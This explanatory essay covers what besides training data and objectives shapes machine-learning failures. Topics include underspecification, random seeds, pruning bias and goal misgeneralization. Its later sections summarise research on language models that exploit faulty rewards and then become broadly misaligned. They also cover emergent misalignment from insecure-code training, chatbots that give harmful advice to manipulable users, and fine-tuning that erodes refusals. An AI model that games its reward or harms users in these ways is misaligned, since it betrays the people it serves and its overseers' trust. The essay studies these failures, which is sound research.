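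The second type raises an old worry about unrepresentative samples. IARC warns against confusing selection bias with unrepresentativeness, and cites the classic study of smoking and lung cancer among British doctors. Doctors aren't typical of the population, but the study helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. The risk ratio among doctors may still differ from the ratio among everyone else. That isn't a defect if investigators want to know what smoking does to British doctors, but it may be one if they want to know how much smoking multiplies the risk in Britain as a whole. Here too, the dispute is easier to settle once the investigators name the population.

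In *The tale wagged by the DAG* (2016), Krieger and Davey Smith object more broadly that "causal inference" in epidemiology has come to mean one approach, built on counterfactuals and graphs. They argue that no single approach should drive the questions epidemiologists ask or limit what counts as useful evidence, and that sound causal inference is more like a complex narrative that scientists put together from different strands of evidence. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt replied to this and a similar critique in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology: misguided or misrepresented?* (2017).

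Part of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hernán and Robins also say that causal inference relies on evidence from multiple sources and can't be replaced by a collection of recipes for data analysis. Investigators have to supply the knowledge that goes into a graph. If they leave out a common cause because nobody has thought of it, the rules will give a definite answer to the wrong problem.

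The objection has more force where the target quantity is hard to define. Body mass index is calculated from height and weight, so it doesn't itself cause disease. It is a proxy for adiposity, roughly how much fat a body carries and where. Hernán and Cole accept that adiposity may cause disease, but say nobody has clearly specified what intervening on it would mean, since diet, exercise and surgery might all change it with different results. They conclude that causal claims about adiposity may be too vague to be useful in clinical practice or public health. An epidemiologist who thinks obesity is plainly an important cause of disease could fairly reply that researchers have started using the method to decide which questions are worth asking.

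## Theory and repeated training runs: what data and objective leave open

When two inputs always vary together in the training data, several rules fit every example and score equally well on the objective. Something other than the data and objective then determines which rule the model follows. Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because they can't tell from the data alone which variables to adjust for.

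### Two inputs that always vary together

Suppose the correct rule is y = x1, and a second input, x2, has nothing to do with the answer. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training has to find the weights w1 and w2. In every training example, x2 happens to be exactly 2·x1. The prediction therefore equals (w1 + 2·w2)·x1, which is right every time as long as

w1 + 2·w2 = 1

The correct weights, (1, 0), satisfy this equation. So do (0, 0.5), (3, −1) and infinitely many other pairs. The squared error is zero for all of them, so neither the examples nor the loss gives any reason to prefer one pair over another.

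Gradient descent, the standard search method, changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. Here x2 is twice as large as x1, so every step moves w2 twice as far as w1. If both weights start at zero, w2 stays at twice w1 until the error reaches zero at (0.2, 0.4). Of all the solutions with zero error, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. A method that selects the smallest sum of absolute weights ends at (0, 0.5) instead. If x2 becomes 0 in use, the right answer is still x1, but the first model predicts 0.2·x1 and the second predicts 0.

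The preferences behind these two solutions are inductive biases. Developers can write some of them into the objective, for instance by adding a small penalty on the weights' absolute values to the loss. Gradient descent's preference for small squared weights is not in the loss, but comes from how gradient descent updates the weights and where they start. From (0.5, −0.5), the same kind of steps lead to (0.8, 0.1), and the model later predicts 0.8·x1. In a real network, the random seed sets the starting weights.

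The data are still a source of this failure in the counterfactual sense, because a single example with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 1 would have ruled out every solution but the correct one. But the data don't explain why one model's output is a fifth of the correct value and the other's is zero. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind. The equally good solutions can be strategies as well as numbers. In the video game CoinRun, for example, heading right and heading for the coin earned the same reward throughout training.

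D'Amour and colleagues give epidemic forecasting as one of their simplest examples. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 20 and one with β = 2.75 and D = 0.4 both grow at 0.25 a day. In the model, more than half the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than half a per cent at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

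### What the standard split of error omits

Learning theorists usually split a model's error into three parts, which add up to the gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest loss that any rule could reach. L(h) is the average loss of a model h over D, which from here on is again the distribution that the examples come from.

- Approximation error is L(best model in the family H) − L(best possible rule). A straight line can't follow a curve, however many points there are to fit.
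- Estimation error is L(best model on the sample) − L(best model in H). A finite sample contains accidents, and the model that fits them best isn't quite the best model for D.
- Optimization error is L(model returned) − L(best model on the sample). The search may stop early or get stuck.

The two-source account can accommodate estimation error, which a larger sample usually reduces, though how large it must be depends on H. It omits approximation error and optimization error, because the family of models and the search are neither data nor objective. Optimization error can even be negative. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. After too many passes, the loss on new text began to rise, so stopping the search sooner produced a better model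 even though it fit the sample less closely.

In the two-weight example, all three parts are zero because H contains the correct rule, the sample has the same pattern as D, and the search reaches a perfect fit. The split misses the failure because it measures loss only on D, where both models are perfect. To include it, we need a fourth term, the loss in use minus the loss on D. When x2 is 0, this term is 0.64 times the average of x1² for the first model and equal to that average for the second. Its size depends on how the inputs changed and on which of the tied solutions the method chose.

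### A correct loss that trains a worse model

It seems natural that the best objective to train on is the one people care about. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found two applications in which it isn't. In one, they trained networks to read chest X-rays, on the assumption that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to build this ratio into the loss. Autor and colleagues compared it with training on an ordinary, unweighted loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. If a network gives pneumonia a probability of q, and the only alternative is no pneumonia, the adjusted prediction is

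99q / (99q + 1 − q)

They scored both kinds of network by the weighted loss on X-rays kept out of training. Over five runs of each, the average was 0.805 for the networks trained on that loss and 0.749 for those with adjusted predictions. The worst of the adjusted networks (0.755) did better than the best of the others (0.796). In a test on photographs, with the extra weight on cats, the averages were 0.033 and 0.024. The effect was smaller on final decisions than on probabilities, and for two of the four lung and heart conditions they studied, there was no average difference in decisions.

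The formula illustrates Autor and colleagues' explanation. A network that puts the chance of pneumonia at 10 per cent should output 92 per cent after the adjustment, and one that puts it at 50 per cent should output 99 per cent. Because pneumonia is weighted so heavily, the best output is high for almost any X-ray, and learning to tell a doubtful image from a fairly clear one reduces the loss only slightly. The weighted loss is right for choosing an answer given what the network has learned, but it weakens the incentive to learn.

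The experiment doesn't establish whether the extra loss comes from the search or from the finite sample, because both affect the loss on new X-rays. Only about 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia, so the weighted loss depended heavily on a few images, and more images might have reduced the extra loss. A defender of the two-source account could also call the weighted loss a bad objective, since replacing it improved the model. But "bad objective" would then include a loss that exactly matches what people want, and developers couldn't fix the problem by restating their goal more carefully.

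### Training the same model again

Retraining a model with a different seed, while keeping the data and objective fixed, is a direct way to find out what they leave open. D'Amour and colleagues used this method to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the training data push every good model towards the wrong rule. For example, in one collection of skin images, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink did help to predict the label, retraining with a new seed would not have helped. In the second, the data leave the choice of rule open, so models that differ only in their seeds should behave differently under new conditions.

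D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

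They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and did the same for other occupations. Across versions, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions were about equally good at the task itself. The accuracy of their skin-condition classifier on particular skin types also varied between copies, but chance could explain most of that variation.

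More recent experiments repeat a language model's entire pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 such runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was very stable across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, in which the loss had spiked during training. Individual answers were much less stable, so two models could have the same score while getting different questions right. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models gave the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

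van der Wal and colleagues also saw measures of gender bias vary between seeds, but they put this down to small and poorly made tests rather than to real differences between the models. The same doubt might apply to the BERT result. There, however, the gender correlations differed between pretraining runs by more than chance would explain, and purely random measurement error would not produce that pattern.

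Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the same family of models through training and measured how much models trained from different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token. For about the first 16 steps, all the models predicted nearly every token with equal probability. Up to step 256 or so, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. From then until step 2,000, they began to use the preceding words and diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, so for a time the models improved while becoming less alike. At the end of training, the models agreed most on common words and differed more on rare words than they had before training.

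The seed can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) further trained two small chatbots on harmless questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured how often the models complied with requests they should refuse. The largest gap between seeds was from 73 to 82 per cent, though some of it may come from randomness in how the models generate answers. The data mattered more than the seed. The extra training made every model less safe, but most of that effect disappeared when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the model's own.

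Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, on how often models failed to refuse. They attributed 49 per cent of the variance to the data recipe, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the order of examples in post-training, all with wide margins of error.

Researchers who train each version of a model only once can easily mistake luck for an effect of the data or the objective. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 1,000-question test with a usual margin of error of plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. Retraining with new seeds moved the score by roughly twice as much. On that test, a difference of four or five points between two datasets would be weak evidence of a real effect unless it appeared consistently over several runs.

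### Whether the order of examples counts as data

In most of these experiments, the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Starting weights are not data, but the order is harder to classify. Changing it can change the result even when the examples and the loss stay the same. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the target at each step. If the first example has a target of 0 and the second a target of 1, the weight ends at 0.5. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.25.

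One reason to treat the order of the training documents as part of the learning method is that the average loss over D does not depend on it. Another is that a problem with the order needs a different remedy from errors in the documents, since checking every document for errors would not reveal it.

PolyPythias is a less clear case. Its software shuffled the documents and then packed them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed put different documents next to each other in the same sequence. This is why van der Wal and colleagues write "batch composition" rather than data order. If an example is a whole sequence, the seed changed the examples themselves, and some of the variation between runs was a difference in data.

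Even if order counted as data, the two-source account would still be incomplete. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helps only if the models differ. They got most of the benefit by varying only the order, and also by varying only the starting weights, so different starting weights are enough to produce usefully different models even when the order is fixed.

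### Systematic preferences and luck

Inductive bias and the seed both lie outside data and objective, but they produce different kinds of error. Suppose that someone trains the two-weight model many times, with starting weights that vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the models should predict 1. They predict 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Their average squared error is

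(1 − 0.2)² + 0.09² ≈ 0.64 + 0.008

The first term is the squared bias, which is caused by gradient descent's tendency toward small weights. The second is the variance, which is caused by differences between seeds. Averaging the predictions of a hundred such models would remove nearly all of the variance and none of the bias.

Differences between seeds thus resemble the random error that epidemiologists leave out of their classification because it shrinks as a study grows. But a developer usually trains one large model and gives it to everybody. Whatever that run learned by chance is then the same for every user, so any resulting error is systematic and does not average out as more people use the model.

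Averaging over runs can help a good deal. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single model trained on a fixed set of 200 million tokens had a projected loss of 3.43 as its size grew without limit. Three models of 300 million weights each, differing only in their seeds, did better when averaged. As the number of such models grew without limit, the projected loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after some tuning.

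Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the split into bias and variance to AI failures generally. They ask whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, and variance grows as its answers differ more between attempts. They give a fixed model the same task at least 30 times, so their variance comes from randomness in the wording of the task and in generating the answer. It does not measure how the model would differ if it were trained again with a new seed.

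Researchers tested several leading models of 2025 on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance but did not change the bias, as theory predicts. A system that acts in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo an action and try again.

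Hägele and colleagues then divide the bias into two parts. One is the gap between the training objective and the intended one, which is the bad objective of the two-source account. The other is the average gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective, which can come from the data, inductive bias or both. The two-source account does not cover the remaining component, variance.

Their results don't show how common bad objectives are, since they chose tasks in which they believed the objective was essentially right. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect it to account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable, because variance and the gap between behaviour and training objective should both shrink. If they are right, the half of the two-source account that concerns the objective will become more accurate with time.

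### Compression changes who is misclassified

Developers make many choices besides the data and objective, and some affect certain groups of people more than others. Pruning, for example, sets most of a network's weights to zero so that the network can run on a phone. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that the damage is concentrated in a narrow subset of images.

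In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined who is in those images. They trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, keeping the photographs and the task the same at every level of pruning. They trained 30 models at each level to separate the effect of pruning from variation between random seeds. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent. But the false-positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom a model labelled blond, rose by 49.5 per cent for men and by 6.3 per cent for everyone else.

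Those are relative increases from low starting points. For men, the rate rose from 0.93 to about 1.39 per cent, and for everyone else from 4.12 to about 4.38 per cent. In the same results, however, the share of blond people whom the models missed rose by 8 per cent among men and by 40 per cent among everyone else, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. The clearest difference is by age, with total errors rising by 49 per cent for older men and by 8 per cent for younger men. Compression therefore changed who was misclassified, but which group had the largest increase depends on the kind of error.

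The data also contributed to this. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training set, and Hooker and colleagues argue that pruning sacrifices rare cases to preserve overall accuracy. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports the same tendency for classes that are rare or complex. But a group's rarity doesn't make the harm inevitable. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), models could lose up to 90 per cent of their weights without added bias, given a suitable pruning method and some further training. The method of compression made the difference, which supports Hooker's broader point.

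Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model doesn't merely reflect the bias in its dataset. If design choices also contribute to harm, developers can reduce it by choosing better designs, which may be less work than collecting comprehensive data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker notes that repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and to have them fully and reliably labelled. Developers rarely have both the knowledge and the labels. Changing how a model is pruned doesn't always require either, but without labels it is harder to check whether the change worked.

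### Whether enough data would remove the choice

A defender of the two-source account can reply that all these effects come from having too little data. With enough examples, the defender would say, different solutions would no longer score equally well, so seeds and inductive biases would no longer affect which one training finds.

This is partly right. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that language models that fitted the distribution of text perfectly would all make the same predictions, and their larger models did slowly converge. But perfectly fitted models would have to agree only on text that the distribution contains. In the two-weight example, a billion more examples with x2 equal to 2·x1 would not break the tie. A perfect fit is also furthest away for rare words, which have few examples even in very large collections.

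Larger models and datasets reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a bigger classifier that had first trained on about 300 million other images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and on 51 per cent of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. For the bigger classifier, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. Both the model and the dataset were larger, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. The comparison also favours the bigger classifier, because its copies shared the same first round of training and differed only in the second.

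Variety breaks ties more effectively than quantity. One example in which x2 is not twice x1 settles the two-weight problem. But to supply it on purpose, developers have to suspect that x2 might not always be twice x1 in use, and a photograph has a vast number of features that might occur together in training but not later. Collecting data from many places will break some of these ties by luck, but not all of them.

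The supply of data is also limited. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold, so they looked for ways to get more from the same text. Their best method combined a much stronger penalty on large weights, larger models and averaging over seeds. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. Developers who are short of data can therefore look for more text or change how they train, but the two-source account includes only the first remedy.

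## Experiments in which a model learned an unintended goal

In goal misgeneralization, a model competently pursues an unintended goal that fit its training feedback. This is the best-known candidate for a source of failure beyond training data and objective, because it can happen even when every training example and reward is correct.

### How it differs from incompetence

Three years before Google DeepMind named its "two possible sources", *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described an agent that could fail in either way. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.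 This failure was incompetence, and it lost the agent few points, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed, steering expertly round obstacles, and kept losing points. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different task instead. The model's behaviour in training must also have fitted that other task. A model counts as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the intended task well. "Goal" here describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model represents a goal internally.

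Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test of whether a path through a grid is better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a device reacting by a fixed rule to whatever lay in front of it. For scripted paths that led to where the goal had been in training, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability of an agent. For scripted paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route, it gave about 7 per cent. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so in their main experiments they inferred the goals from what the agents did.

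### The coin at the end of the level

The most famous of these experiments uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

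The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared their trained agent with a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 new levels, and the program collected it in 55.50 per cent. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and holes. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence.

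They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

### From remedy to cause

There is a good case that the data were the source of the failure, since adding a little variety to them fixed it. The 100,000 training levels differed in many ways, but in all of them getting the coin meant going right. The developers could have placed the coin randomly even without knowing about the failure, because randomizing whatever might vary is ordinary practice in reinforcement learning. The data therefore count as a source if a source is something that would have prevented the failure had it alone been changed.

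The case against blaming the data is that it contained no error. Every reward was correct, and both goals earned the full reward, so the learner determined which one was learned. Another learner might have gone for the coin. Langosco and colleagues lean this way. They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but not in use. They argue that almost every real task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. On this view, the extra levels correct the problem but their absence didn't cause it, just as a lack of glasses doesn't cause blurred vision.

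These answers conflict only if a failure can have just one source, and the definition allows several. The remedy's success proves that the data were one source, but it doesn't show whether the learner was another. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the learner and keeps the data and the reward the same.

### The same training with different results

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, came close to running it. They started from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently choosing colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the comparison was uneven, because shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time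 and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

The first batch consisted of 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. This is probably because agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and one that relies on green will also head for a green line. On plain black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference.

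The seed changed the training levels as well as the starting weights, so the data weren't strictly fixed. But on black backgrounds every level showed the same yellow line, and the levels differed only in their walls and positions, so nothing in them was evidence for red over green. The particular levels may have affected the outcome by accident, but nobody could have found a fault in them.

Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly not have seen one like it.

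In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds, so running right looks like a systematic preference. They also found different preferences in two parts of a single agent's network: the actor, which chose the moves, and the critic, which estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not visibly differ between levels with and without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. From the same levels and rewards, the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". But the two parts have different losses, so a defender of the two-source account could attribute the difference to the objective.

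Armstrong and colleagues tried a different learner on CoinRun. Their program, ACE, trained on the ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving rewards. It formed two candidate rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". A version that pursued the average of the two collected the moved coin in 65.42 per cent of test levels. Another version asked a person to choose between two pictures, one for each candidate. After further training on the chosen reward, it collected the coin in 71.70 per cent. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learner either, because ACE also received new images and, in the better version, one bit of human feedback. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to establish which of these differences mattered.

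### When a few examples separate the goals

In CoinRun the two goals tied exactly. Often the training data do separate them, but only in a few cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of levels, and the best possible score in any level is 1. Regret is the best possible score minus the score that the mouse actually gets. Here are two imaginary mice:

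| | Score, cheese in corner | Score, cheese elsewhere | Average score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Standard training maximizes the average score, so it favours the mouse that ignores the cheese, while training that minimizes the greatest regret favours the mouse that seeks it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training gets within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard whenever the levels that distinguish the goals make up a fraction ε or less of the training levels. But a policy whose greatest regret is within ε of the smallest possible stays within ε of the best score on any mix of the same levels.

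In their experiments, standard training produced the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, models trained with any of these methods learned to go to the cheese. The methods worked less well when regret was hard to estimate, and in one task the most flexible of them, using the cruder estimate, did worse than standard training. Replaying levels can't help if none of them distinguishes the goals, but a version that could edit levels to make new ones sometimes solved that problem.

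This remedy doesn't establish whether the failure came from the objective or the training data, because it changes both. The objective changes from maximizing the average score to minimizing the greatest regret. The method implements this by changing how often the agent encounters each level, which changes the data. The same problem arose with the rare hazards in the driving example.

Sometimes developers can't supply the missing examples. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever she preferred, but she usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants. No record from before the pandemic could have contained her choices during it. If we count only changes developers could have made without foreknowledge, it is hard to call the data a source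 of this failure. A system that asked Alice whether she wanted to meet in person or online would have avoided the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree, but warn that this may make a system too cautious to be useful.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Evidence from language models is more recent and harder to interpret. In a harmless example, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of an expression's two unknown variables and then evaluates the expression. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

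The experiments that have drawn the most attention train models on bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained a model that had already had safety training, using insecure computer code. This could produce misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards, because a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harm while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

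*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. Prompts are part of the training data, so the data changed, but the code was as insecure as before. The new prompts changed what the code implied about whoever was writing it. One hypothesis is that the original examples strengthen a harmful "persona" that the model had already learned from human writing, and that examples with a benign purpose do not.

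As in CoinRun, the training examples fit two kinds of model, one that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well and one that behaves badly everywhere. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found the broadly misbehaving model much easier to reach than the narrow one. They could get the narrow one by adding a term to the loss that penalizes departures from the original model's outputs. So the broad effect depended on the learner's tendency toward broad misbehavior, which a different objective could override.

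Zhang and colleagues studied training dynamics, the model's earlier state and the data separately. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow examples fell. They then varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage, to see whether any schedule produced a model that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful improvement, though they tried this with only one model and one dataset of risky financial advice.

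The model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between questions afterwards. The model's earlier state therefore explains part of the result, but not all of it, because the same model's score on a given question varied noticeably depending on which narrow dataset it was trained on.

One result suggests that bad examples alone don't explain broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public forum and made two datasets, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either dataset made the models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. However, Paulo and colleagues note that benign versions of bad-advice datasets had no comparable effect.

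Paulo and colleagues then traced the effect to individual examples. They trained models on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about careers, cars or education. For each piece, they estimated how far the model would shift towards harmful answers if that piece had slightly more weight in training. They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining, with 12 seeds for each test. When the model was trained on all the career advice, about 45 per cent of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

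All of these examples were bad advice, and a separate harmful-text detector rated every one of them unsafe. Yet removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, although its ratings were more useful in some other tests. The most influential examples also varied between model families and sizes, so one model's influence estimates were less useful for filtering another model's data. The harm an example does therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it.

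### Generalizing from a faulty reward

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a faulty reward can have similarly broad effects (summarized in Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). Models that learned to exploit rewards in the company's training environments became misaligned more generally, both on safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks. Several countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the exploit.

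Inoculation leaves the reward as faulty as before, and the model can still learn to exploit it. But it changes how far the bad behaviour spreads, as did giving an educational purpose for insecure code. The faulty reward explains why the model learned to cheat, but explaining why cheating spread to other tasks also requires explaining how the model generalizes. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that Anthropic used closed models and published limited training details, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the work or tell how far it applies to other models.

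In their own experiments, Eshuijs and colleagues used 11 openly available models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. The reward was a simulated user's satisfaction, and half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that would harm them later. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot answers "Go for it!" The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. This gap tended to shrink with model size when the chatbot played a therapist (correlation −0.84), but to grow when it gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

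In the therapist setting, models could earn high rewards with either harmful or safe answers, and the larger models mostly learned to give safe ones. So a faulty reward can allow harmful behavior without requiring it. The experiments used only eleven models and simulated users, so they are limited evidence about the effect of model size, but that effect reversed sharply between settings.

### How often correct feedback leads to the wrong goal

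CoinRun and the agent that followed its partner fit the strict definition of goal misgeneralization because their feedback was correct. The insecure-code and reward-exploitation experiments don't, because the models were trained to behave badly. Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, where being informative and being harmless go together. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of the people who built InstructGPT guessed that the labellers had disagreed. Settling this would require the training labels, because the answer alone isn't enough evidence.

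The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found "little evidence" that goal misgeneralization was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems, though it might explain why users can get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. The entry on goal misgeneralization in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no such judgement. Its example is still the game with the coin, which is not evidence about chatbots.

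Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight worrying properties of AI systems. They rate goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", on evidence limited to narrow experiments, few studies, or both. The rating grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the review leaves out Anthropic's November results.

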